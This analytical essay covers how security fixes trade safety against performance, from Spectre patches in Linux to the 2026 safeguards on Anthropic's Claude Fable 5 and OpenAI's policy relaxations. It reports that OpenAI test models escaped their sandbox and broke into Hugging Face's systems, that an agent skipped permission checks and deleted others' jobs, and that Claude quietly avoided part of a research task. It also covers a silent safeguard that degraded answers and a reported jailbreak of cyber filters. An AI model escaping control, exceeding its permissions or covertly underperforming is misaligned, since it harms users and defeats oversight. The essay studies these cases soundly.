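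The makers of a faulty fix can withdraw it without changing their minds about how much performance the protection is worth. Intel still wanted customers to have the variant 2 protection, and its reason for withdrawing the microcode disappeared once engineers had repaired it. If a fix works but slows computers too much, there is no repair to wait for, so leaving it off means accepting the danger indefinitely. That decision needs a better justification, and somebody should revisit it when new attacks appear.

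STIBP slowed computers, and developers had partly misunderstood what it did. Its description suggested that it separated the predictions of two programs, but Gleixner (2018) concluded from the slowdowns that it "simply disables the branch predictor more or less completely", and Torvalds called it a "go really slow" mode. Developers would probably have chosen a different default if they had measured it first. The hardware also matters. Phoronix's *AMD Adding STIBP "Always-On Preferred Mode" To Linux* reported that AMD later asked Linux to keep STIBP always on for some of its processors.

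### How developers could narrow a fix without abandoning it

Selective protection was the most useful tool. A browser constantly runs code from strangers, while a weather simulation on a laboratory's own computer may run none. Letting programs request STIBP limited most of the slowdown to those that needed it. But the kernel mostly can't tell which programs trust one another, so a sensitive program runs without STIBP if its developer has never heard of it.

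Switches let the owner of a machine overrule the default. They suit these flaws because whoever turns a protection off usually owns the data at risk. In a cloud data centre, though, the provider may make that choice for thousands of customers. Linux also has so many switches that few administrators understand them all. Linux 6.17, released in September 2025, introduced controls that group the switches by type of attack. An operator whose computer hosts no virtual machines can now turn off the protections that only virtual machines need, without looking up each flaw.

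Some newer processors have a protection called enhanced IBRS, which already blocks the attack STIBP was meant to stop. Tim Chen (2018) of Intel therefore switched STIBP off when enhanced IBRS was active. Canonical used similar reasoning when it pointed to the kernel's defences.

This reasoning can hold in one configuration and fail in another. In 2023 researchers at Google reported that Linux also left STIBP off on machines using an older form of IBRS. To save time, the kernel turned IBRS off while ordinary programs ran, so programs that had explicitly asked for protection from other programs on the same processor core ran without it. A developer who removes one protection because another covers the same danger needs to test that the other is on when an attack could happen.

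### What the lack of known attacks can show

Nobody has publicly documented a major criminal theft that used Spectre or Meltdown, but working tools exist. In 2021 a French security researcher, Julien Voisin, found a Spectre exploit on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files. The exploit could read the file of scrambled passwords on an unpatched Linux machine, and it appeared to come from a commercial kit for testing security. The same year, Google published a demonstration that leaked data from the Chrome browser at about a kilobyte per second, which is slow for copying a database but fast enough for a password or an encryption key.

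These attacks are hard to count because they read data without changing it and look much like ordinary computation. A company that discovers a stolen password may never learn how the thief got it. If investigators recognised 1% of successful attacks, there would be a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that they had recognised none after 100 attacks, and about a 5% chance after 300. Having no known attacks would then be poor evidence that there had been fewer than a hundred, though good evidence that there hadn't been thousands. At a detection rate of 0.1%, there would still be a 37% chance of having recognised none after 1,000 attacks.

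The record of no attacks also comes mostly from a period when the protections were in use. Operating systems and browsers adopted them within weeks of the 2018 disclosure, so attackers had less reason to invest in these methods. If many operators now remove the protections because no attacks have occurred, they may be removing part of what prevented attacks.

Schneier supported Ubuntu's decision for different reasons. He said the attacks are hard to get working, useful data is difficult to extract, and attackers have far easier ways in. This is a stronger argument than the absence of reports because researchers can test how difficult an attack is. It applies better to a home computer than to a cloud server, where a determined attacker can rent space beside the target. Clive Robinson, a reader of his post, objected that Schneier was also assuming researchers had already found all the important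 types of attack.

In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, a Spectre attack that let someone renting a virtual machine steal secrets from the software hosting it, despite the default protections of the time. Linux developers responded by clearing the branch predictor only when control passed from a virtual machine back to that software. This slowed computers by about 1% in common uses.

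## How the limits on Claude Fable 5 were set and changed in 2026

Anthropic made its decisions about Claude Fable 5 privately and explained them afterwards, whereas Linux developers argued about the slowdown from processor patches on public mailing lists. Most of what is known about Anthropic's decisions therefore comes from the company itself. Anthropic changed the model's safeguards three times in the two months after launch, and in November it announced that it had stopped releasing new frontier models (its most advanced ones) to the public.

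| Date in 2026 | Decision, and who made it | Stated reason | Figure published | Figure missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launched with broad filters | To release safely and soon | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | Share of diverted requests that were harmless |
| 10–11 June | Anthropic made a hidden safeguard visible | Users should know about safeguards | Hidden version: about 0.03% of traffic | Rate for the visible version |
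| 12 June | The US government restricted access, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone | A reported way around the safeguards | None | A standard for when to intervene |
| 30 June | Anthropic added a cyber classifier, working with the government | To block the reported technique | Over 99% of cases blocked | Rise in false positives |
| 7 August | Anthropic narrowed the biology filter | To reduce false positives | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Rate of missed harmful requests |
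| 30 November | Anthropic announced a pause in general releases | Misuse filters below the necessary standard | None | The standard |

### 9 June: launching with broad filters

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart, to a small group of approved organisations. The company had kept this level of ability from the public since April, when it gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations that defend important software. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards.

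Anthropic accepted broader filters than it wanted so that it could launch sooner. Its *System Card* (2026) for the two models says the company put robustness and coverage first and planned to improve precision later. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, made the same argument in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). She expected the filters to block some harmless requests at first.

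In biology, Anthropic gave two reasons for going beyond the narrow bioweapons filter it already used. It was worried about well-resourced attackers seeking help with dangerous research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. For example, Mythos 5 outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although nobody had trained it for the task. Doctors use such viruses to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

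Much of the lost performance resulted from Anthropic's discretion, because its danger thresholds did not determine how broad the new filters should be. The company judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its higher biological threshold, the ability to replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons, though it found this much harder to judge than for earlier models. It also placed the model in the lower of two cybersecurity risk tiers, but added filters in both fields anyway.

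The figure of under 5% of sessions appeared on launch day, so it must describe testers and early customers. Anthropic gave more detailed evidence about protection. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. These tasks are openly about attacks, so the result is weak evidence that the safeguards catch disguised ones. For disguised attacks, Anthropic cited a bounty programme in which outsiders found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

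In June, Anthropic said that "most" biology and chemistry requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8. It did not say until August that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a better filter would have taken weeks or months. That seems about right, since the more precise version arrived 59 days after launch, although the company was also handling a cyber problem during that time.

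None of the announcements names the person who decided how many harmless requests to block. The Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement on how the new model's abilities affected Anthropic's latest risk assessment, which is a separate question from how much usefulness to give up.

### A hidden safeguard becomes visible

The launch safeguard that caused the most anger limited Fable 5's help with work such as building the systems that train large language models. Anthropic feared that the model would help other developers build powerful AI faster without matching protections. The system kept using Fable 5 instead of switching to Opus, but made its answers less effective without telling the user, for instance by altering the prompt. Anthropic estimated in the original system card that this would affect only about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations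 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*).

The loss could have been severe for those organisations. The safeguard would have weakened about 30% of the answers they received if they sent 0.1% of all traffic, or about 3% if they were ten times as active as the average customer.

Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) quoted several of them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, found it appalling to lose access in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, so the technology would still advance and Anthropic's advantage would grow.

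Anthropic backed down by the next day. It explained, in a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, so the company could release it quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called that "the wrong tradeoff" and began sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice. It warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers, but did not estimate how many.

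In an online discussion of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's Silent Safeguards*, one user reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning preprint. Opus 4.8 did the work well enough that the user would not have noticed the switch without being told. Under the original silent design, a researcher in that position would not have known there was anything to complain about, and an outside tester would have recorded a weak answer instead of a blocked request. Customers also could not have checked the claim that there were very few false positives. The visible version may well block more harmless work, but people can count the blocked requests. Willison welcomed the change and wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

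### 12 to 30 June: the government intervenes

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

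According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way to phrase requests to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it named could produce the same demonstration. It regarded the work as routine defence that its filters blocked only out of caution.

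Even so, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic argues that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, which is one reason for its 30-day data retention rule.

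Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flagged. Mercor's before-and-after test is the closest thing to a public estimate.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, their verdict does not explain why the earlier safeguards justified taking the model offline. In its account, Anthropic does not say whether CAISI assessed how often the new classifier would interrupt programmers. The company promised to give government testers early access to future models and safeguards so they can test both before a broad release.

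The government allowed some American organisations to resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

If Anthropic was right about the risk, the new classifier is hard to justify on safety grounds alone, because it stopped Fable 5 from doing something that other models would still do and got in the way of ordinary programmers. It makes more sense as a way to get the model back online. Users couldn't use the model at all while it was offline, so almost any rise in false positives was better than waiting. The government may have considered the bypass more serious than Anthropic did, or worried that a small gap would lead to a larger one.

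### The safety margin and the severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers were supposed to block. "Dual use" describes work that can help both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
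| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The safety margin consists mostly of low-risk dual-use requests and some benign ones. A network administrator who asks for help scanning the company's own public servers may be refused because the request resembles the first step of an attack.

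The categories also depend on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, but wants to let it find the rest so that defenders can fix them. As other models improve, the same request can move from high risk to low risk, and the filter should loosen even if Fable 5 has not changed.

After the June order, Anthropic complained that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. An assessor scores four things:

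- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
- how easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn the technique

The sum gives a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can already do, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious because, in this example, no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

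By that rule, the jailbreak Amazon reported would probably also rate CJS-0, if Anthropic described it correctly. The government treated the same finding as grounds for export controls. A shared scale might have prevented such a large disagreement, but only if someone other than the developer helped decide the scores.

The scale helps a company judge how much harm a fix would prevent and how urgently to act. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary protections immediately for the most severe jailbreaks. But the scale does not measure how many harmless requests a fix would block, so it would give no reason to prefer a fix that interrupted a hundred programmers over one that interrupted a million.

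### 7 August: narrowing the biology filter

Anthropic loosened its biology filter by retraining the classifier to make finer distinctions. Staff rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution to add detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and prepared new training data. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

Users could now expect more help with laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons, and healthcare workers could expect more with clinical tasks. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, though that model was now Claude Opus 5, an improvement on Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that rerouting these requests left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

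The announcement's text gives no rate for missed harmful requests. Anthropic wrote only that it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research. Readers can't tell from the 85% figure whether protection weakened. Suppose the old filter diverted 1,000 biology requests, 50 of them dangerous, and the new one diverts 150 of the same requests, an 85% drop in fallbacks. If those 150 include all 50 dangerous requests, the number of harmless requests diverted falls from 950 to 100. If they include only 30 of the dangerous requests, the new filter diverts 120 harmless ones and lets 20 dangerous ones through.

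Retraining can reduce both kinds of error, so there is no particular reason to think protection got worse. But the same announcement warned that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, which makes the unpublished rate more important than the published one. Anthropic might reply that disclosing it would help attackers, but they would learn little from a single overall rate about how to get past the filter.

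### Trusted access

Even a much better classifier could not judge some requests from the text alone. A security consultant and a thief may ask for the same help breaking into a network, and the difference is who is asking and whether the network's owner has agreed. Trusted access deals with this by giving vetted users looser filters.

At launch, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software, and planned to add others in consultation with the US government. It also planned to let a small number of life scientists use the model with the biology and chemistry filters off but the cyber filters on. It has since introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals in the field access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards.

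A strict public filter is easier to defend if the people who lose most from it can get an exemption. The value of an exemption depends largely on how long approval takes and who receives it. A student or a researcher at a small laboratory may need the model as much as a scientist at a large drug company, but find it harder to pass vetting. In June, vaccine researchers had to use Opus 4.8 while Anthropic arranged access for the first biologists. The company could have reduced their loss by opening the biology programme on launch day, even without a better classifier.

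### 30 November: pausing general releases

The next version, Fable 5.1, kept extra safeguards. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 1 September, lists additional restrictions in biology and cybersecurity. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced the pause in general releases, which had already delayed some launches.

Amodei said the pause in releases would last until Anthropic could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The quoted passage gives no error rate, test or deadline and names no outside judge, so customers waiting for a new model can't tell how close the classifiers are to that standard.

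The six weeks in the headline of Johnson's article refer to a delay in training, which the article treats as the same delay as the release pause. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Anthropic was also postponing the training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that no specific incident had prompted this. Anthropic has therefore not promised to end the release pause in January, when it will review its progress.

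Amodei described the delays as costly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. Investors did not seem alarmed, but one day's share price is weak evidence about the cost of a pause, particularly when several announcements come at once.

### The arguments about Anthropic's choices

Anthropic defends broad filters on the grounds that a company can loosen a filter that turns out to be too strict, but cannot take back advice it has given to someone building a weapon. Launching with crude filters also let programmers and lawyers use the model two months earlier than waiting for refined ones would have. The August update supports the company's claim that it meant the broad filters to be temporary. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part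 of its lead for its mission, and that its example puts pressure on competitors to behave responsibly.

Some critics thought the filters were too strict. Goldman reported that even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, found them "a little too trigger-happy for launch". In Vals AI's tests, refusals reduced the model's performance far more in graduate-level science than across the general index. Scientists gave up a great deal of performance so that everyone else could have the model sooner, and the announcements give no indication that anyone consulted them first.

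Mowshowitz (2026), by contrast, considers even Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that by racing to stay in front, the company encourages others to race too. On this view, the main problem with the June launch was that Anthropic released such a capable model at all, and the accuracy of its filters matters less.

Both complaints could be right, since a filter can block harmless school biology and still fail to stop a skilled attacker. Anthropic's argument justifies being too cautious for a time better than it justifies withholding the figures. By August the company had measured the fall in biology fallbacks well enough to announce it, and it presumably also had some measure of the harmful requests the filter missed.

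### Which decision rule fits the record

Of the four rules described earlier, the one that best fits these decisions is to set a required level of safety and meet it with the least possible loss of performance. In June, Anthropic insisted on strong protection and used the only biology filter it had that seemed strong enough. In August, it said it had kept that protection while greatly reducing the loss, as the rule requires once a better filter exists. In November, no available filter was good enough, so Anthropic held the models back.

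A cap on performance loss describes Anthropic's approach less well, because the company never announced one and released the 30 June classifier with an unquantified rise in false positives. Its engineers may still have used caps internally, as they did when tuning classifiers in 2025. The company also spoke of tradeoffs, which suggests weighing benefits against drawbacks, but it never said how many blocked requests it would accept to prevent one harmful answer. Anthropic did make a tradeoff when it reversed its decision on the hidden safeguard, but it weighed openness against false positives and speed of release.

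The comparison is complicated because the four rules assume that the candidate fixes already exist, but in June Anthropic was choosing between using a crude filter immediately and waiting for a better one.

Anthropic could presumably have made its filters broader again, as it did in June, instead of pausing in November. There are two possible reasons it didn't. Broader filters may not have been safe enough, perhaps because attackers could still disguise their requests. In that case, the pause followed directly from requiring a level of safety that no filter could yet provide. Or broader filters may have been safe enough but blocked too much harmless work to be worth releasing. In that case, Anthropic was applying a regression limit without publishing it.

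## Pressure to loosen the limits, and ways to resist it

When Anthropic narrowed Claude Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, it published how much diverted requests fell but not how often the filter missed dangerous requests. The first number is easier to collect, and customers ask about it far more often.

### Why most of the pressure favours loosening

People notice at once when a filter blocks their harmless requests, and they can complain. Someone whose dangerous request gets through has no reason to report it, and the harm may come months later to a person who has never used the product.

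Suppose the invented company from the first section has installed fix A and is considering going back to its old filter. The old filter would refuse 4,000 fewer harmless requests per million requests and let 3 more attacks through. If one refused user in 100 complains, and the company learns of one successful attack in 1,000, it would receive 40 fewer complaints per million requests but only one extra report of harm per 333 million. By the time that report arrived, the company would have avoided about 13,000 complaints and let through about 1,000 extra attacks.

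Commercial pressure usually works in the same direction, because a customer who is refused can move to a rival. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pointed out that AI companies have little incentive to be honest about the technology's risks.

Safeguards also take up computing power that a company could use for research. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Constantin reported that OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so was not monitoring it.

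A visible incident can reverse the pressure. Anthropic added a stricter cyber classifier in June 2026 after the government intervened, although the company considered the reported danger small.

### Choosing a test that gives the desired answer

A team that wants to keep or drop a fix can often find an accurate number to support its case. In Vals AI's tests, counting Fable 5's refusals as failures barely changed its general score but sharply lowered its science score. A safety team could cite the general score to defend the fix, while a product team could cite the science score to argue against it.

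Whether a safety filter looks looser depends on the baseline. Fable 5's August biology filter diverted far fewer requests than the launch version, but it probably still blocked more than the narrow bioweapons filter on earlier models.

Repeating a test also helps a bad fix pass. If a fix's true loss equals the limit, it has a 5% chance of passing one non-inferiority test at the usual significance level. A team that tries ten independent samples and reports the best has a 40% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Similarly, a product team that dislikes a good fix can keep testing until one sample makes it look bad.

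Companies can also change what they test for and how long they spend testing. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, notes that Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons now covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts. He worries that this leaves out other ways a model could help someone make such weapons. In 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, and a shorter review will usually find fewer problems.

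### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

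There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If anyone can already get dangerous help from another company's model, a strict filter at OpenAI inconveniences its users and prevents little harm. But Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. One weakness is that the least careful company can set the standard for the rest. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attacks and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could reduce its rate to 55% and still be "more protective", and it could go lower if the rival's rate fell. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI judges whether it has met that condition.

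OpenAI may be able to take rivals into account without the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework requires no special announcement for that. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, argued that the framework specifies so little about the required level of assurance that it isn't much of a commitment.

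The clause was still in place in September 2026, as far as the public record shows. OpenAI had announced in August that it would develop the framework further, but on 1 September it was still applying the framework to the Astra model and linking to the April 2025 announcement that includes the clause, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The clause requires a notice, and no public one is known, so OpenAI has probably not invoked it formally, though rivals' conduct could have influenced its ordinary decisions.

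Other companies have made similar reservations. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

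Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not have the required safeguards ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. This is the clearest public case of competition loosening a safety commitment. The current policy still lets Anthropic argue that rivals pose similar risks, but if it relies on that argument, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic voluntarily paused general releases.

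### OpenAI's relaxations in late 2025

OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's handling of mental health in the summer and autumn of 2025, after the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued the company. On 14 October, chief executive Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would relax the restrictions in most cases. He said the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems, and that the company had now mitigated the serious risks and had new tools. He also planned to allow erotica for verified adults from December, citing the principle of treating adults like adults.

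OpenAI published supporting evidence 13 days later. In difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. The company also estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI chose the test conversations to be hard, so the 9% failure rate doesn't apply to all of these users, but even a much lower rate would affect many people.

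These results supported the claim that the model had improved but didn't show how it would behave once OpenAI relaxed the restrictions. Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, argued in the New York Times that the public should not take the company's word for it, and he called for figures to be published regularly.

In December, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free and cheapest paid plans to slower reasoning models for difficult questions. Users could still select a reasoning model themselves, and OpenAI presented the change as giving them more choice. Wired reported, citing an unnamed source, that the switching had reduced ChatGPT's daily users. Reasoning models also cost more to run.

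The change mattered for safety because in September OpenAI had begun sending some conversations with distressed users to reasoning models, which it said followed its safety guidance more consistently. At the December launch, OpenAI reported that in tests its new default model gave fewer undesirable answers about suicide and mental health than earlier ones. If those tests represented real conversations well, the company had less need to switch models for safety.

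### 133 million exchanges without bioweapon classifiers

Nobody seems to have argued for the largest known gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards. The company first released models with bioweapon classifiers in May 2025. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to models without the classifiers and generated around 133 million exchanges.

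Anthropic explained in its August 2026 risk report that the traffic carried a flag meant only for internal use. The flag turned off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer would see a dangerous conversation unless someone went back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

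Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had typed, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. These figures are reassuring, but they come from a single AI reviewer, and without its miss rate nobody can tell how many dangerous conversations it overlooked.

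The gap had also made an earlier safety judgement too optimistic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, the company rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low" in February but later concluded that the rating should have been "low".

Mowshowitz was most concerned that similar mistakes might remain undiscovered. He pointed to another case in the same report, in which an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task. Old instructions let the agents it started skip permission checks, and staff noticed only after the agent deleted other people's computing jobs.

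### The case for looser limits

Strict filters can hinder people who defend against attacks. In *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a security specialist at Cisco Talos describes how Hugging Face's main commercial AI model refused to help with forensic work on the July break-in. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run itself, but the change delayed its response.

Bianco argues that attackers avoid this penalty by choosing models that don't refuse. Hugging Face had the expertise to switch quickly, but most organisations lack it. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready.

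He doesn't say how long the delay was, and one incident can't show how often this happens. The incident also began with models running under reduced safeguards, so it is evidence for stronger controls in one place and looser ones in another. Still, his argument gets stronger as freely available models improve. If attackers can get equally good help elsewhere, a filter prevents less harm but delays defenders just as much.

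Refusals can also obstruct safety research. Anthropic asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave, for a controlled experiment. Claude improved existing methods but avoided inventing new ones, and the researchers found out three days later when they read its notebook. Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic should want Claude to agree to such requests, but he thought Claude should refuse openly.

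He also argues that if a company can never loosen a limit, its staff will be reluctant to set a strict one. But he thinks the bar for loosening should be much higher than it is now, especially when a company wants to change a rule because of a pending release.

### How to tell a correction from an erosion

A correction to a limit should rest on new evidence about the danger or the safeguard. One test is whether the same evidence would have persuaded the company without complaints or an approaching launch. The claim that "other models can already do this" can count as evidence if somebody runs the same requests on those models, as Anthropic did after Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's filters. A rival's looser filter does not show that the rival's model is equally capable.

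The company should also measure missed harms on the same cases before and after the change. Any increase, compared with either the original version or the latest one, should stay within a margin set in advance.

The pattern of past decisions can also help reveal pressure to loosen the limits. If new evidence were equally likely to favour tightening or loosening, ten loosenings in a row would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. But a company that deliberately starts with a filter that is too strict should expect to loosen it more often, so the test works best if the company states at launch whether it expects to tighten or loosen the filter.

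| Change | Reason given | Public evidence about missed harm | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's mental health restrictions, October 2025 | Better tools and a safer model | Test results for the model, but not for the relaxed version | Possibly a correction |
| Automatic switching in ChatGPT, December 2025 | More choice for users | Better test results for the new default model | Probably a correction, with a commercial motive |
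| Classifiers off for contractors, May 2025 to April 2026 | None, because a flag was misapplied | None until a later review | Erosion |
| Fable 5's biology filter, August 2026 | Too many harmless requests diverted | Anthropic's assurance, without a rate | Probably a correction |

A commercial motive doesn't make a change wrong. It does mean that outsiders need better evidence than the company's own satisfaction with the result.

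### Remedies and their record so far

OpenAI's 2026 pause, which followed from its framework's rule about the Critical level, is the best AI example of a limit set before the results were known. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. By 18 August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had never before paused development over safety concerns.

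The commitment therefore had some effect, but it specified when to stop and not the conditions for restarting. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical but hadn't done so. It had to write the missing requirements while its largest planned training run was on hold, and some Astra work continued in environments that met the new requirements. OpenAI has since adopted a more precise rule for its monitoring. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. No major AI company has published a comparable limit on how many harmless requests a fix may block.

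Sign-off by people outside the product team has a weaker record. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The board can reverse those decisions, but no reversal is publicly known. When OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update, testers who had doubts could not block it. A safety team shouldn't decide alone either, because people may blame it for missing an attack but seldom for refusing a student's harmless request. An independent reviewer should be accountable for both kinds of error.

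Publishing the rates of both false alarms and missed problems helps outsiders find flaws. Anthropic published both for the system that monitors its staff's use of AI. A second round of screening cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but for two kinds of monitoring result, it also discarded most of the real problems the first round had caught. Mowshowitz could therefore ask whether the discarded problems followed a pattern that a misbehaving model might exploit.

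Expiry dates would suit exemptions like the contractor flag. If the flag had expired every 90 days, somebody would have had to renew it three times in those eleven months. No major AI company is known to have made such dates a general rule. An expiry date works only if the exemption ends when nobody renews it. Exemptions from the EU's ban on lead and other hazardous substances in electronics have end dates, but they stay in force while officials consider a renewal request. Some that were due to end in July 2021 were still in force years later because officials decided late. Anthropic is instead building technical controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

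Outside testing has produced more visible results. Mowshowitz concluded from the August risk report that the UK AI Security Institute was much better than the company's other methods at finding new ways around Anthropic's filters. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make to its February risk report, and also recommended larger and more detailed staff surveys. When Anthropic published the August report, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of it.

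Outside tests can also create exemptions, because testers often need models with reduced safeguards. After incidents in testers' environments, Anthropic asked every organisation with such access to its unreleased models to commit to security practices. Most outside tests look for harm that safeguards miss. Companies would need to commission tests for wrongly refused requests too. Otherwise, a reviewer could approve a filter that was safe but nearly useless.

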